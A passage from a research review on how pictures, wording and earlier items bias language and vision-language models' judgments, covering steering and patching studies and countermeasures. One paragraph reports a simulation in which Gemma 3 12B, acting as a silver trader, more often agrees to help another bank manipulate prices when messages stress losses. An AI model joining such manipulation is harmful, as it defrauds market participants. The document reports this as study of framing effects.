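All of these experiments used text. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that had models rate a series of emotional pictures and measured how each rating depended on the earlier ones, though one may have appeared elsewhere.

The existing results don't allow a safe prediction of how a model's ratings will shift across a series of photographs. When a model judged several items by the same standard, its judgments of borderline items tended to move away from the others. But in the experiments with emojis and with pictures shown before an investment, judgments moved toward the picture, which accompanied the target but wasn't being rated by the same standard. In a series of photographs, the model rates each one but may also treat them all as parts of a single sad or happy story, so either effect is possible.

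A good test would have models rate the same neutral photograph alone, after five sad ones and after five happy ones. The models would rate the earlier photographs in some runs and only see them in others, which would show how their own answers affect the later rating. Researchers could also begin every run, even those with only the neutral photograph, with examples ranging from very sad to very happy. Because the models would then know the range in every condition, any remaining shift would be harder to attribute to recalibration. Giving people the same series would provide the human baseline that most of these studies lack.

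## Evidence from inside the models

The experiments so far change a model's input and record its answers, so they can't show what happens in between. A gloomy photograph might lower a rating because the model treats it as a clue about the thing it is rating, or because the photograph's negative valence carries over to the model's next judgment. In open models, researchers can look for this carryover directly by recording and changing the vectors that the models compute for each token.

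### Patching and steering

Activations are the values of these vectors at a given layer. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again and replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the one recorded from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

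Steering adds a general direction instead of copying one activation:

1. Record the model's activations while it reads positive material, and again while it reads negative material.
2. Average each set and take the difference, *v* = positive average − negative average.
3. Give the model another task and add a multiple of *v* to its activations, so that new activation = old activation + *α* × *v*.
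4. Compare its answers with those it gives without steering, and with those it gives when a random vector of the same length replaces *v*.

Researchers can also remove a direction *v* from an activation *h*. If *v* has length 1, the dot product *a* = *h* · *v* measures how much of *h* lies along *v*, and *h* − *a* × *v* is the activation without that component.

### Good news and bad news at different depths

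In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) patched activations from good-news and bad-news sentences into neutral ones. In one set, the good sentence is about being accepted into a PhD program, the bad one is about being rejected, and the neutral one is about receiving an email from the program. The study used 100 such sets and three small models. It scored the models' reactions by the average log-probability of words like "congratulations" and "happy" minus that of words like "okay" and "sorry".

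Bad news typically had its largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the layers, and good news 53% to 66% of the way. Venkatesh concludes that the models process the two separately, but also suggests a simpler explanation. Words like "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive, so a model may need little context to recognize bad news.

The scoring may also contribute. Of the six words on the negative side, only "sorry" suggests bad news. The others, such as "noted" and "ordinary", are flat. Other word lists ranked the sentences fairly similarly, but that check covered the strength of the models' reactions, not the layers.

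Adding the good-news direction raised the score for at least 92% of 50 neutral sentences in every model, but adding the bad-news direction had no consistent effect across models. The study is therefore better evidence for a positive direction that can influence answers than for a separate negative one.

### Choices between meaningless zones

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether steering affects a later choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 56 short first-person passages for each of four positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). Berg and Kaiser recorded each model's middle-layer activations on these passages and subtracted the negative average from the positive one to get a vector. They then removed from it the ten main directions along which activations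 on 96 neutral passages varied, so that it would reflect valence more than general features of text.

In each session, the model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and described its experience there. Steering was on for one zone and off for the other. The model then chose where to continue, with steering off. It favored the steered zone more strongly when the steering had been more positive.

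The model's cheerful or gloomy descriptions were still in the conversation, so reading them might have been enough to shift its preference. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser ran a second experiment in which the model wrote every description without steering. They steered it only while it reprocessed the text about one zone, so the words were the same in every condition and only the stored results of the computation differed. They measured preference by the choice margin, which is the log-probability of the steered zone minus that of the other zone.

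The margin still rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma 3 27B. In those five, directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects. The effect reversed when the question was which zone to avoid.

The valence seemed to attach to the zone rather than the visitor. In the three models tested, steering passages about visits by someone called Maya moved the model's own choice 99% to 108% as much as steering passages about the model's own visits.

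This makes the experiment different from priming, in which valence carries over from one thing to another. A carryover that made both zones equally attractive would cancel out in the choice margin. The experiment therefore shows that valence can stay with its object and affect a later choice, but it does not show that valence spreads to unrelated objects.

A model can also represent valence without acting on it in this way. In OLMo-2-32B, the valence vector was nearly the same before and after the later stages of training, but its effect on choice was small in the base model and grew mainly during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

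### Emotion vectors from stories and faces

The same process can explain picture priming only if valence from pictures affects a model in much the same way as valence from words. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, built one set of vectors for six emotions from stories and another from pictures. They added these vectors to the image tokens while three models named the emotion in photographs of faces.

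The table shows how much the log-probability of the added emotion rose for one set of photographs:

| Model | Vector from pictures | Vector from stories | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | +4.96 | +4.77 | +0.19 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | +2.19 | +1.88 | +0.11 |
| Ministral 3 8B | +1.29 | +1.20 | +0.02 |

An increase of 4.77 multiplies a probability by about 118, and an increase of 1.20 multiplies it by about 3. The vectors from stories worked nearly as well as those from pictures, although the two sets pointed in rather different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.15 to 0.31. The effect was fairly specific to emotion. Steering changed Qwen3-VL's answer about emotion on 47% of photographs but its answer about the person's gender on only 2%.

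Xing and colleagues then asked Qwen3-VL whether the picture was safe or dangerous. These are the changes in the log-odds of "safe" for two sets of photographs:

| Emotion added | RAF-DB faces | AffectNet faces |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −2.60 | −1.42 |
| Fear | −1.98 | −1.13 |
| Disgust | +0.18 | −0.31 |
| Sadness | +0.52 | −0.30 |
| Surprise | +0.83 | +0.51 |
| Happiness | +0.77 | +0.59 |

In the first set, the anger vector divided the odds of "safe" by about 13. Disgust and sadness didn't clearly push the answer toward "dangerous", as they should have if valence alone determined it, so the vectors seem to carry something more specific, such as threat. This test didn't compare vectors from stories with vectors from pictures, so the two kinds have been shown to have similar effects only on naming emotions.

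Unlike the zone experiment, another test provides evidence of carryover. The added emotion affected Qwen3-VL's answers about the assistant and about someone who wasn't in the picture roughly 70% as much as its answers about the person in the photograph.

### How a picture colors a neutral text

In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with the effect of an actual picture instead of adding an artificial steering vector. They gave Qwen3-VL 4B a neutral text to continue, such as "I found a piece of paper in my pocket", along with either an emotional picture or a copy edited to remove the emotion. A happy picture turned the story towards relief and gratitude, and a sad one turned it towards loneliness.

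The researchers then patched activations from the emotional run into the neutral run. Patching was most effective at the picture's tokens in the first 8 layers, at the text in the next 11, and at the final token, from which the model starts its continuation, in the last 17. These patches increased the frequency of the intended emotion in the continuations by 15.0%, 16.2% and 17.3%, respectively. This suggests that the picture's emotion first enters the representation of the neutral text and then shapes what the model writes.

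In the middle layers, sadness, anger and fear involved some of the same attention components, but happiness did not, which is consistent with a representation of negative valence. Disabling the components identified for anger weakened the anger in the continuation, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen components made little difference.

However, the prompt asked the model to continue the text "with emotion", so it was reasonable for the model to take the emotion from the picture. The model also wrote a story rather than making a judgment. An unrelated picture might affect a rating through the same route, but this experiment doesn't test that.

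### A shared representation of valence?

These studies suggest how an unrelated picture could tilt a judgment. The picture's tokens carry a valence, attention spreads some of it to the question and the answer, and the model then responds as if the question itself had been more positive or negative. In a simplified form,

shift caused by the prime = *c* × Δ*a* + *R*,

where Δ*a* is the change that the prime makes in the valence component, *c* is the effect of each unit of that change on the judgment, and *R* is everything that happens by other routes, such as using the picture as a clue.

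Steering shows that changing an internal activation shifts the model's judgment, but the researcher chooses the size of that change. Priming experiments, such as Ong's with kind and selfish pictures, measure only the total shift in judgment. Neither method measures how much of an ordinary prime's effect comes from the change it causes in that activation.

Ordinary text can change the valence component. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), negative emotional sentences at the start of a prompt lowered it, and the sentence with the largest effect also increased refusals by 30%. The lower valence may not have caused the extra refusals, since the sentence could have produced both effects separately.

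The same paper proposes that steering works by making words with a matching valence more likely. A gloomy picture could then make the model more likely to answer "negative" without changing how it evaluates the target. This explanation fits the zone experiment less well, because neither zone's name is a positive word and the effect reversed when the model chose a zone to avoid.

The closest test of whether a wording effect works through such a direction went against the prediction. In a simulation by Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, another bank asks Gemma 3 12B, acting as a silver trader, to help manipulate the price. Messages that stressed losses raised the share of requests it went along with from 5% to 25%. (They added a reason to help, so this isn't a pure framing effect.)

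Margolin took the difference between the model's activations after a loss-worded request and after a neutral one. Adding this difference lowered the probability that the model would go along with the request by 6.4 points compared with adding random directions, and subtracting it after loss-worded requests raised the probability by 9.2 points. Both effects were the opposite of what was expected, so a direction that distinguishes two wordings is evidently not always the one through which they influence a choice.

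Reading a list of phrases that evoked loss raised the probability by 20.3 points. Adding the change that the list caused in the activations, without the list itself, raised it by 9.6 points. But reading a list that evoked gains raised the probability by almost the same amount as reading the loss list (20.5 points). Valence can't explain why opposite lists both raised the probability, though emotional intensity or the extra text might.

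### Removing valence during a priming experiment

A direct test would keep the prime but remove its effect on the valence component. Ong's experiment would be a good place to start, because the pictures shifted the choices of Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model, by 8.6 points. Researchers would first build a valence vector from other pictures and texts. They would then run the game with kind, selfish and neutral pictures, and replace the valence component in the first two conditions with its value in the neutral one:

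new activation = old activation + (*a*neutral − *a*) × *v*.

This removes only the valence that the picture added and leaves the valence of the question itself. The share of the effect that depends on valence would be

1 − (shift after replacement / original shift).

For example, if the shift fell from 8.6 points to 2, the share removed would be about 77%. Researchers could test whether any equally large change has the same effect by making changes along random directions and along directions unrelated to valence.

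If the shift stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because valence may also lie along directions that the vector misses. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used the emotion components of two small models' activations to classify tweets as positive or negative with about 89% to 91% accuracy. Yet removing those components lowered the models' own accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.4 points more than random removals of matched size. The models may have made little use of this information, or they may also have encoded it elsewhere.

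Removal had a larger effect on judgments of faces. When Xing and colleagues removed the emotion vectors' components from Qwen3-VL, its accuracy at naming emotions fell from about 99% to 81% on one set of photographs and 78% on the other, while random removals made almost no difference. Because most of the ability survived, researchers who find that a prime still works after removal would need to check that valence is no longer readable from the activations before concluding that the prime works through something other than valence.

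The reverse experiment would add only the valence component from the run with a selfish picture to the run with a neutral one. If adding the component reproduced the shift in choices and replacing it removed the shift, that would strongly support the shared-valence explanation. None of these studies includes either experiment with an unrelated picture.

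## Experiments that try to remove the effects

Researchers have also tried to remove context effects for practical reasons, usually without establishing how they arise. They have changed the instructions, the input, how a batch of items is organized, and the model's activations.

### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

Ong repeated the game with kind and selfish pictures after adding the words "Ignoring the image" to the request. In another version, which covered only the three open models, the prompt told the model to "think step by step, using Theory of Mind and planning ahead". (Theory of mind means working out what someone else is thinking.) The table shows how much more often the models chose D, the uncooperative move, with selfish pictures than with kind ones, in percentage points:

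| Model | No countermeasure | "Ignoring the image" | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 10.1 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 8.6 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.4 | 3.2 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0 | 1.2 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.3 | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 0.05 | −1.1 | −3.3 |

Telling the models to ignore the image reduced the shift by a statistically significant amount only in GPT-4o. Gemini's shift fell by more, but its results varied so much between pictures that the drop could be due to chance.

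Even GPT-4o may not have ignored the pictures. When the prompt told it to ignore the image, it chose D less often with both selfish and kind pictures, but its odds of choosing D were still about 7 times as high with selfish pictures as with kind ones, compared with 5 times before. The estimate of 7 is very imprecise because GPT-4o chose D only about three times in 6,000 choices with kind pictures. Pixtral clearly didn't ignore the pictures. Given the same instruction, it chose D 63% of the time with kind pictures and 72% with selfish ones, compared with 37% with no picture.

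With step-by-step reasoning, the priming effect was no longer significant in Qwen or Pixtral, but it may not have disappeared. Based on the variation between pictures, the 95% interval for Qwen's remaining shift runs from about −0.5 to 4.9 points, so more than half of the original effect could remain. Pixtral's interval runs from about −1.5 to 2.9 points, which rules out most of its original 10-point shift. Ong also tested the reduction itself and found it significant in both models, which is good evidence that the prompt weakened the effect.

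The reasoning prompt also changed how often the models chose D. Averaged over both kinds of picture, the share of D choices rose from 34% to 58% in Qwen and from 68% to 81% in Pixtral, and fell from 79% to 70% in LLaMA. These changes are larger than the priming effects that the prompt was meant to remove. They don't explain the weaker priming, because its effect on the odds of choosing D also shrank (from a factor of 1.6 to 1.04 in Pixtral and from 1.5 to 1.1 in Qwen). The prompt also mentioned the other player and planning ahead, so this strategic advice could have helped as much as the reasoning did. Reasoning also makes answers slower and more expensive.

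Zheng reports that the GPT models' investment decisions became "almost rational" with a reasoning model or a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. A picture should have little influence on a model that calculates the average payoffs. This fits the results for gambles, where reasoning helped most when arithmetic identified the better option. But the finding is in some tension with Zheng's broader conclusion that the influence of memory on these models is not "an easily rectifiable bug".

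### Changing what the model receives

Another approach is to rewrite the question before the model answers it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three models and 32 of their advice scenarios, at four probabilities and with three runs of each prompt. In one version of the prompt, they instructed the model to work out both complementary probabilities and base its advice on them. In another, they stated both probabilities in a standard form, so that a user's "60% chance of success" or "40% chance of failure" became the same pair of numbers.

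| Prompt | Recommendation differed between gain and loss wording | Increase in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational question | 34.2% | 0.363 |
| Instruction to consider both probabilities | 22.8% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities in standard form | 6.7% | −0.010 |

The instruction removed about a third of the changes in advice, and the standard form removed about four fifths. The remaining 6.7% rate of change is close to the 7.1% rate of disagreement between repeated runs of the same conversational question. However, answers to prompts in the standard form might vary less from run to run, in which case a small framing effect could remain.

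The standard form makes the two prompts nearly alike, so its success doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to wording. This may not matter in practice. Complete descriptions also shrank people's framing gap in DeKay's experiment. The method needs a stated probability, two clear outcomes, and software that restates them correctly. Zhang and colleagues also point out that consistent advice can still be bad.

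Ong instead deleted the written explanation of the payoffs, so that Pixtral had to read them from the red and green payoff table. The table was a hard case because the model needed its numbers but not its colors. Pixtral then chose D 0.4% of the time when cooperation was green and 8.1% of the time when cooperation was red.

Ong next hid between 50% and 90% of the image tokens, starting either with those that received the least attention or with those least related to the instructions. To check whether Pixtral could still read each table, Ong asked it eight questions about the contents, such as what was the most player A could lose in one round.

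The color effect shrank steadily only when more than 70% of the tokens were hidden, and it remained significant until 90%. But at 80%, Pixtral's written reasoning showed that it could not make out anything in the picture, and its correct answers appeared to be guesses. Masking therefore destroyed the useful information before it removed the color effect, possibly because the colors filled whole cells of the table, while each number occupied only a small part of one.

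### One conversation per item

Starting a new conversation for each item removes the influence of earlier items by design. It takes more computation because the software can't reuse its processing of a shared conversation. Temkit suggests that users who can't do this for every item do it only for items on which the model is unsure, because the verdicts on those items shifted the most.

A verdict from a new conversation isn't necessarily better, since GPT-4.1 Nano was too strict about good code when it judged each piece separately.

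Temkit also tested whether the order of items in a batch affects the verdicts. Three models each judged all 21 items on a topic in one conversation, so the conversation history contained the model's own earlier verdicts. The fixed order ran from clearly good items to borderline ones to clearly bad ones, while the interleaved order mixed good and bad items.

In the fixed order, the items went from good to bad, and the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% about two thirds of the way through. Temkit describes this as drift caused by the accumulating verdicts, but acknowledges in an appendix that a model with no memory of earlier items would also have said "no" more and more often. The lack of drift in the interleaved order isn't evidence that interleaving helps, because the bad items no longer came at the end.

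Comparing each verdict with the same item's verdict in a new conversation avoids this problem. By this measure the fixed order did better, with an average shift of 1.5 points, which could be chance, against 11.6 points in the interleaved order. (Temkit calls the second a shift toward "no", but the formula and the description in the main experiment contradict each other, so its direction is uncertain.) The average for the fixed order could still be small because opposite shifts cancelled out. Temkit recommends mixing the items, but this experiment doesn't support that advice. Using many random orders, as Li and Ding did for research proposals, would test it better.

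Lowering the temperature has not been shown to reduce the effects either. In a small test of GPT-4.1 Nano on code, the shift was 28 points at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 and 11 points at 1.0, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Asking the model to reconsider

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, address a related problem, in which a model relies on a social stereotype under one wording of a question but not another. In one example, only a man and a woman are left after a party. One question asks who was acting calmly and reasonably, and the other asks who was acting irrationally. The text gives no clue, so the correct answer to both is that it is impossible to tell. (These are opposite questions, not two descriptions of the same fact, so they only approximate attribute framing.)

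DeFrame calls the model four times:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite wording.
3. It writes a guideline for answering both versions fairly and consistently.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

Lim and colleagues score bias from −100 to 100, where 0 means no overall tendency toward or against the stereotype. A model's framing disparity is the difference between its scores under positive and negative wording. Across eight open models, DeFrame reduced the size of this disparity by 92% on average and the size of the bias by 93%. On questions about disability, for instance, Llama 3.2 3B's disparity fell from 41.4 points to 2.7.

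Much of the benefit may come from asking the model to revise its answer. When Llama 3.1 8B only had to check its answer for bias, its disparity on disability questions fell from 12.3 points to 2.1, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. On gender questions, however, revision alone increased the disparity from 3.9 points to 5.1, while the full method reduced it to 2.5.

The results were also less consistent for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve an insurance claim. When Lim and colleagues compared decisions about women and men, the framing disparity fell sharply in Qwen2.5 7B but grew in three of the eight models.

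A more serious problem is that DeFrame instructs the model to fall back on answers like "cannot determine" when there isn't enough evidence, and that kind of answer was correct for every stereotype question in the test. A program that always answered "unknown" would have shown no bias and no framing disparity. The benchmark also contains questions with a clue that settles the answer, but Lim and colleagues left those out, so their results don't show whether a model using DeFrame would still follow the evidence.

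### Steering toward stated values

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the model's activations while it processed the prompt, without further training. Their tests used choices between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal duties. They rewrote each scenario or its options to emphasize particular values, short-term or long-term consequences, or vivid details.

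Their method, VALIGN, has three parts. A system prompt, which is a general instruction placed before the user's text, tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and let its core values guide it. The method then adds a vector *w*, recorded when the model was asked which values it bases its decisions on. Finally, it removes four directions, *v*₁ to *v*₄, along which the activations varied most when the wording became more or less vivid or changed its time horizon:

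*h*′ = *h* + *αw* − Σ [(*h* + *αw*) · *v*ᵢ] *v*ᵢ,

where *h* is the original activation and *α* sets the strength of the steering.

The table shows how often the new wording changed a model's decision:

| Model | No countermeasure | Instruction to be objective | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

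Step-by-step reasoning also increased the number of changed decisions, unlike in Ong's game. If a model chose between two options at random, its decision would change about half the time. The instruction to be objective may therefore have made the models' choices more random rather than more sensitive to framing.

Instructions sometimes helped, however. Hwang and colleagues also tested a general instruction about values without steering. In the system prompt, it reduced the rate of changed decisions by 7.8 percentage points in LLaMA, 0.9 in Mistral and 10.3 in Qwen. The full method, which included steering, reduced it by 15.4, 3.7 and 11.2 points, so steering added very little for Qwen. The instruction worked much less well when placed just before or after the question.

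VALIGN also reduced the effect of wording on some models' decisions more than on the probabilities behind them. When the wording stressed short-term or long-term consequences, the share of decisions that LLaMA changed fell from 30.2% to 13.3%, but the average shift in its answer probabilities fell only from 0.283 to 0.263, on a scale where 2 is a complete reversal. VALIGN may mainly have made close decisions rarer, so that a shift of the same size changed fewer decisions.

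LLaMA with VALIGN changed its decisions less often after reframing than the ordinary model did after a paraphrase (18% to 23%). Its decisions may have become more stable in general, which is useful only if they still change when the facts do. VALIGN also requires a separate set of vectors for each model and access to the model's activations, so people who use a closed model through a company's website can't apply it.

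### When the context is evidence

A countermeasure can also remove sensitivity that users want. VALIGN suppresses directions linked to the difference between short-term and long-term consequences. In medical triage, where this kind of rewording changed 78.8% of LLaMA's decisions, timing can be a good reason to treat one patient before another. Some rewritten options also change the facts. In a public spending scenario, a community's "immediate needs" became its "enduring needs", which might well lead a careful decision-maker to choose differently.

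Telling a model to ignore an image makes sense if the image is random, but pictures from Wikipedia articles helped models answer Yoshida and colleagues' factual questions. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would lose that benefit.

Restating probabilities in a standard form carries a smaller risk. It keeps the numbers but can hide that the user chose to mention failure, which may be a sign of worry. Zhang and colleagues accept that different advice is sometimes justified when the user's preferences are unclear. A system could state the probabilities of both success and failure, then ask how much a loss would hurt instead of guessing from the user's wording.

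A good test of a countermeasure would therefore include both relevant and irrelevant context. Jiang and colleagues' experiment already does, since some of its photographs match the word and others are unrelated to it. The ideal countermeasure would remove most of LLaVA-1.5's response to unrelated photographs and leave its response to matching ones unchanged, because that response was already about the same as people's. A countermeasure that halved both responses would look successful in a test with only unrelated photographs, even though it would make the model's response to matching photographs less like people's.
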